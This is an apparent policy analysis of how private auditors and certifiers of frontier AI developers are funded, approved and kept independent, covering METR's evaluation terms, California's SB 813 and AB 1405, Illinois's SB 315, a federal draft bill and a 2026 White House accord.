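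METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same approval requirement applied to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

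METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, and its report contains plenty that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. But a developer that disliked a report could give its next model to another evaluator. A legal duty to provide access would protect evaluators better than any disclosure rule. This is an advantage of Hadfield and Clark's compulsory system over a voluntary one, although that advantage would be much smaller if the developer could still replace its regulator after a bad report.

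The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, wants to expand this field but doesn't conduct audits. Brundage described it as a think tank in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include Fathom, which campaigns for private certification, and the insurer AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no executives have.

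*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI led, has a similarly mixed list of authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and AIUC, as well as Ball and his critic Weil. Most did not have to endorse every claim. Many of these organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, which is a reason for caution about the paper's optimism. Its account of how little access auditors have is more credible because it doesn't make them look good.

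Few people have the skills to audit AI developers, and Kahn notes that developers often hire them away with high pay. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. His paper would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. These compromises are sensible while so few people are qualified.

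### How many certifiers could five developers support?

Rules in other industries typically limit the share of an auditor's yearly fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Even with a 15% limit, an auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven of them. With five frontier developers paying equal fees, a certifier that served all of them would get 20% of its fees from each and would have no competitors. If two certifiers shared the five, each developer would provide a third or a half of its certifier's fees.

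A certifier paid $1 million a year by one developer would need about $5.7 million from other clients to meet the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also serve non-frontier companies, or that the limit for AI might have to be higher. With a higher limit, though, a certifier could depend on one client for more of its income and so have more to lose by failing that client.

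There may also be too little money for several strong certifiers. If each of the five developers bought one second-level audit a year for $1 million, certifiers would earn $5 million in total. AVERI's planned budget is about $460,000 per employee per year, so $5 million would pay for about eleven people, or five or six at each of two certifiers. If continuous third-level audits cost each developer $4 million a year, an assumed figure, the revenue would pay for about 43 people, or about eleven at each of four certifiers.

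Large accounting firms could enter the market without depending on AI audits for revenue, and they could hire specialists as subcontractors. But they would need to keep audits separate from any consulting they sold to the same developers. Specialists could also work for several certifiers, so the field could keep a variety of methods even if only two or three certifiers were licensed. Sharing specialists would save money, but the certifiers would also share those specialists' mistakes.

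A public levy would end certifiers' dependence on one client for fees. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay at the third level and above, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy could also pay for a second certifier that the market would not support. But it would make the arrangement less of a market, since the government would decide how much oversight to buy.

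Auditors may be unwilling to take the riskiest clients because they have far less money than developers, and a company whose share price fell after a bad report might sue them. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, but warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. Combining such protection with Ball's safe harbour could create that gap for harm from misuse.

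### The Toronto workshop and what a pilot could test

On 15 April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto brought together 33 experts to work out how a government could put regulatory markets into practice. The institute, whose first director was Hadfield, published their findings in 2025. The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada’s economic future* (2025) says the participants came from government, large technology companies, AI testing businesses, nonprofits and universities.

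According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the workshop report concluded that the foundations were in place but three areas needed work. Governments needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster procedures. The market needed licensing systems, insurance and guidance. Pilot projects would then test how to license and evaluate private regulators.

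Leaving the first item unresolved is a major gap, because without a clear goal the licensing authority has nothing to measure. Participants were discussing a proposal by the host's former director, and some worked for businesses that might sell services in the new market, so their list of obstacles is more persuasive than their confidence in the foundations. Fathom was still working on similar questions in February 2026. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop it held in Paris that month, with panels on technical testing and market incentives.

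As a sign of progress, the institute cites an outside evaluation of a customer service tool at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. TELUS and the insurer Armilla tested the tool in two languages for performance, robustness, bias and fairness. A customer service tool is a good subject for a pilot because its mistakes are frequent enough to count. If a chatbot gives wrong billing information in one conversation out of 100, a sample of 3,000 conversations should contain about 30 errors. A government could repeat the sampling to check the private regulator.

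A pilot for frontier models would have to test the regulators more than the models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. An authority could also plant known flaws in a model and count how many each applicant found. By the rule of three, an applicant that found all 60 planted flaws would have shown a miss rate below 5%. Such a test would take weeks instead of centuries, but it would cover only the kinds of flaws the authority had thought to plant.

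## Laws and agreements that use private certifiers and auditors

California and Illinois each adopted part of the private regulator idea in 2026. A California agency will approve private AI auditors, but nobody has to hire one. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, but no public body will approve the auditors. Six AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors. The state laws take effect in stages until 2029, so for now they show what lawmakers and companies would accept, but not yet how well the auditors do their work.

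### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, was amended in 2025 to propose a system for certifying AI. In the first AI draft collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three years at a time. Each organisation applying would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that escape their developer's control. Once designated, it would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

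In return, a certificate would have given the company an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the victim proves everything else. The defence would have covered any personal injury or property damage that a certified model caused, making it broader than the safe harbour in Ball's paper, which covers only misuse by other people.

Each later draft changed the protection or the body that would approve certifiers.

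| Version | Who would approve the private body | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft, 2025 | The attorney general | A certificate defeats the claim |
| Second AI draft, 2025 | The attorney general, after writing rules on risk plans and conflicts of interest | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission on AI standards | None |
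| July 2026, after committee amendments | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Final law, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a certified chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a patient sues. Under the first AI draft, the developer could have won by showing its certificate. Under the final law, the developer can show the jury a clean audit, but the patient can respond with an email in which an engineer warned about this exact failure, and the jury decides how much weight to give each.

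American courts already tend to treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. The final clause therefore probably changes little, though it may spare developers from arguing over whether a jury should hear about an audit. The audit must follow a standard that the state has identified, but the auditor doesn't need state approval.

California didn't adopt the central bargain in Ball's proposal. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, favours a rebuttable presumption for certified companies, but the law doesn't contain one.

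### Approval without a duty to hire

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor. In California, a sponsor is often an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Fathom calls a government-approved private body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, told the committee that under this model the state sets the outcomes it wants, such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them.

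The final law keeps the IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when it will suspend or remove them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, much as Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators do. The reasons for removal include dishonest reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. An approved IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant funding changes.

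The final law sets no outcome for the IVOs to verify. The July draft would have required a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for the legal minimum and one for developers that went well beyond it. The second set had to include criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose and the people it might affect. That was vague, but a public body would have had to make it more precise. Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, but it doesn't have to write any safety standards itself. One competent IVO could judge a model mainly on how often it refuses dangerous requests and another on how well the developer guards it against theft, and the law would provide no common standard for comparing them.

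The law lets the assessed company pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An IVO could still be lenient to keep customers, as New York's garages were.

Supporters and opponents argued mostly about the commission. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they take effect. The group praised the bill for leaving them to a standing body that could update them, but complained that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, wanted a central body to coordinate AI policy.

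The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to consult the public and defend its standards in court, as agencies normally do when making rules. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to adding another set of state rules, and pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut that were based on different assumptions.

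The legislature then dropped the commission, which answered the Chamber's complaint about expertise but removed the part that the Alliance had praised most. Working groups now advise the agency, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies will therefore have a say in who is qualified to inspect them. Their engineers know things the agency needs to know, and including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria in its own favor, but the companies could still all push for more lenient inspectors.

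The final bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. A bill like this one, which requires nothing of AI developers, is easier to pass than one that imposes requirements on them. Several earlier California bills lost their audit requirements before becoming law. For example, an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the enacted version does not.

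The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups gave a reason for resisting such requirements in a letter about another bill, AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. This was broadly accurate, but without a requirement, few auditors have enough paying work to build a profession. California set up the qualifications first, which is a sensible way to solve this problem if a requirement to hire auditors follows.

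### A register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, deals with the auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A red team's attempt to get weapons advice from a model would probably not count, unless a state law required the safeguards being tested.

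According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and submitting its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services and procedures. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show minimum experience, but its staff must together have the skills for each audit, and the agency can add professional standards. The public register must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

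The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. It can't audit systems it helped to design or run. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months.

The legislature relaxed one of these rules. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only forbids staff to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. Because few people are qualified and developers pay far more than most auditing organizations can, a one-year ban might have driven people out of auditing. But under the final rule, an auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer can apply as soon as the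 audit ends, and so has a reason to write a report that pleases the company.

Enforcement depends on complaints. When someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The California Board of Accountancy instead investigates complaints against licensed accountants.

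It is unclear who would complain about a lenient audit. The law requires the auditor to give its report to the client, but does not generally require the auditor to publish it or send it to the state. The client is unlikely to object to a lenient report, and rivals and victims may never see it. The auditor's own employees are the best-placed witnesses, and the law sensibly forbids the auditor to silence or punish them.

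Neither California law requires routine re-checks like those in Gujarat, but AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their findings for at least ten years. An investigator could use that evidence to reconstruct an audit later.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported the bill.

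The audit requirement applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these conditions, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws with the same thresholds, but they only require developers to describe how they use outside experts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

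The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The main rule requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. But the developer decides how much testing is enough and what level of risk is acceptable.

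Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Developer A's framework promises 1,000 hours of expert testing for biological risks before each release, and Developer B's promises ten. If A does 900 hours and B does ten, A has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while B has complied, although A tested its model ninety times as long. An auditor might still criticise B's internal controls, and readers of the published framework might notice how little B promised. The law relies on that publicity to discourage weak promises, because it sets no minimum amount of testing.

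The rules on access are stronger. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Outsiders will therefore see more of an audit under Illinois law than California's AB 1405 guarantees, though the developer can redact trade secrets and details that might endanger security.

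A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. It is also about the lowest cost that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a second-level audit, so in its first year a developer could pay the maximum fine for about the cost of complying. The risk to its reputation and the higher fine for later violations are stronger reasons to hire an auditor than the first fine.

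Illinois regulates the auditors very lightly. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. A column in The Korea Times (2026) pointed out that auditors have no licence, register or disciplinary board, so the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The penalties in the bill's text before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) apply to developers and not to auditors.

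A developer could therefore choose the most lenient auditor it could plausibly call competent. But Latham & Watkins expect few organisations to qualify in the short term, because accounting firms often lack knowledge of AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence. The law still improves on the current situation, in which a developer can refuse any outside audit.

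A developer that had to convince Illinois that its auditor was competent could hire one that California had approved. Illinois doesn't require this, but California's approval would probably help a lawyer defend the choice. Hadfield and Clark hope that governments will rely on one another's licences, and this would be an informal version of that.

### A federal draft that combines the two

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It contains both the public approval that Illinois lacks and the compulsory hiring that California lacks. The Assembly committee describes how it would work:

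1. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation licenses IVOs and sets their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice.
2. Each large frontier developer hires a licensed IVO twice a year, and gives it prompt access to staff, records and unredacted documents.
3. The IVO checks that the developer is obeying the law. It also assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate.
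4. The center reviews the results, can refer problems to the attorney general and publishes regular summaries.
5. The center can suspend or revoke the licence of an IVO that breaks the rules.

The word "adequate" matters most for safety. An Illinois auditor who finds that Developer B kept its promise of ten hours of testing can report that B complied. A federal IVO would also have to consider whether ten hours was enough. The draft would therefore give a private body some discretion. The developer would also have more to gain from a lenient IVO, because reasonable people can disagree more easily about whether testing was adequate than about whether ten hours of it took place.

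The division of work might also avoid the Fifth Circuit's objection to private enforcement, because an IVO would only report its findings and public officials would decide whether to punish anyone.

Congress could override state AI laws with a federal one. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting its emergency management agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document as compliance with the state's own law. The bill's text requires the federal rules to include independent audits at least as strict, in substance, as those in Illinois, so a weak federal rule could not replace the state's audits this way. Congress could still end those audits by barring states from regulating frontier developers. That would please TechNet's members, who dislike following different rules in each state, but it would leave the country with no compulsory audits unless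 the federal law included its own.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the government to look at new frontier models before release, if their developers agree. In his statement on signing the two California laws, Newsom called for action from "every level of government" (quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

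### What the companies have promised

Frontier developers have also moved towards outside inspection, at least in public. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI legislation and Anthropic released a framework for regulating advanced AI. Anthropic's framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would see an unredacted version of the company's latest risk report and have access to its most capable models.

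The evaluator would publish its own review and state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk. It would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential, but the developer generally couldn't restrict what else the evaluator published. This would give evaluators more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, when its report needed OpenAI's approval.

Anthropic also wants the government to consider licensing evaluators, and to pay them directly or through a pooled fund so they don't depend on any one developer. This is the closest any of these plans comes to Gujarat's central fund. It would work better if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator, but the framework doesn't require this.

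In an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued for an authority like the FAA. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei accepts much of Leicht's argument that only a government can stop a dangerous release, but he leaves the testing to private bodies. Such a law would bind Anthropic, though the company could also afford expensive testing more easily than a smaller competitor could.

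In September, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and see how staff respond to a warning, which outside testers of a finished model normally can't do.

Someone who works beside a company's engineers every day also risks coming to see problems as they do. Unlike the engineers in the FAA's older system, an AI developer's embedded evaluators don't report to a public agency, and a company that let them in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

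### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls should monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an external auditor and a committee of the company's board provide further oversight.

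Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", which is accurate because the companies write the controls, choose the auditor and decide what to do about its findings. The external auditor makes this a little stronger than ordinary self-regulation, because at least one person outside the company will know the findings.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the companies have settled the standards to audit. The auditors could help to improve those standards, but they would then be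 judging rules they had helped to write, which California's AB 1405 tries to prevent.

None of the commitments Reuters lists covers who is qualified to be an auditor or whether the public will see the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this sort of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule limiting this work to accredited firms. But the question is fair, and Illinois hasn't answered it either.

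The accord has no penalties of its own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, as it did over Zoom's claims about encryption, and it might treat a broken promise under the accord as deception. This would work only if the promise were specific, because the commission could easily show that a company had hired no auditor but would find it very hard to show that an auditor had been too lenient.

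Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In October, Trump set up a group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027. If the companies' auditors have found serious problems by then, the government will need some way to hear about them.

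### Whether any of these is a regulatory market

The table compares the arrangements. It includes the federal draft, which has no legal force.

| | Is it compulsory? | Who approves the auditor? | Who chooses and pays? | What does the company gain? | What happens to a lax auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency approves IVOs, while other auditors only register | The company | Evidence to use in court | The agency can remove it and refer it to the attorney general |
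| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | The developer | It avoids a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | The law sets no penalty |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | A federal center | The developer chooses and presumably pays | It complies with federal law | The center can suspend or revoke its licence |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Nobody outside the company | Presumably the company | Public trust | No public penalty |
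| White House accord | No | Nobody outside the company | The company | Public trust, and perhaps a delay to stricter rules | No public penalty |

None of these is a regulatory market as Hadfield and Clark define it, with a required outcome, competing licensed regulators and a duty to hire one. California has licensing but no duty to hire, Illinois has a duty to hire but no licensing, and the federal draft has both. The federal draft comes closest, but its IVOs could not write binding requirements or fine anyone.

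These laws use private bodies more as auditors than as regulators. In Illinois, the auditor checks a company against its own framework, under rules set by the legislature. This avoids some of the democratic deficit, since no private inspector decides how much risk the public should bear. But the developer makes much of that decision when it writes its framework, and it has even less claim to do so than a private inspector would.

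The technical deficit also remains. Illinois leaves the developer to define precisely what a safe model must do. California lets IVOs propose their own measurements but sets no target. If its agency used the working groups to set one, even for a narrow matter such as how often a model helps with a known cyberattack, the state would be much closer to testing Hadfield and Clark's idea.

All five arrangements let the company choose its auditor, the feature with the worst record in other industries. Lawmakers have mostly kept that choice but left out one or both of Hadfield and Clark's safeguards: required outcomes and a credible threat of revocation. The omission does little harm while hardly anyone can do the work and developers take whichever auditor they can get. It will matter more if the laws succeed in creating a profession, because several auditors will then compete for the same few developers.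 Illinois could reduce the danger before its first audits in 2028 by requiring a public agency to approve auditors and assign them to developers.
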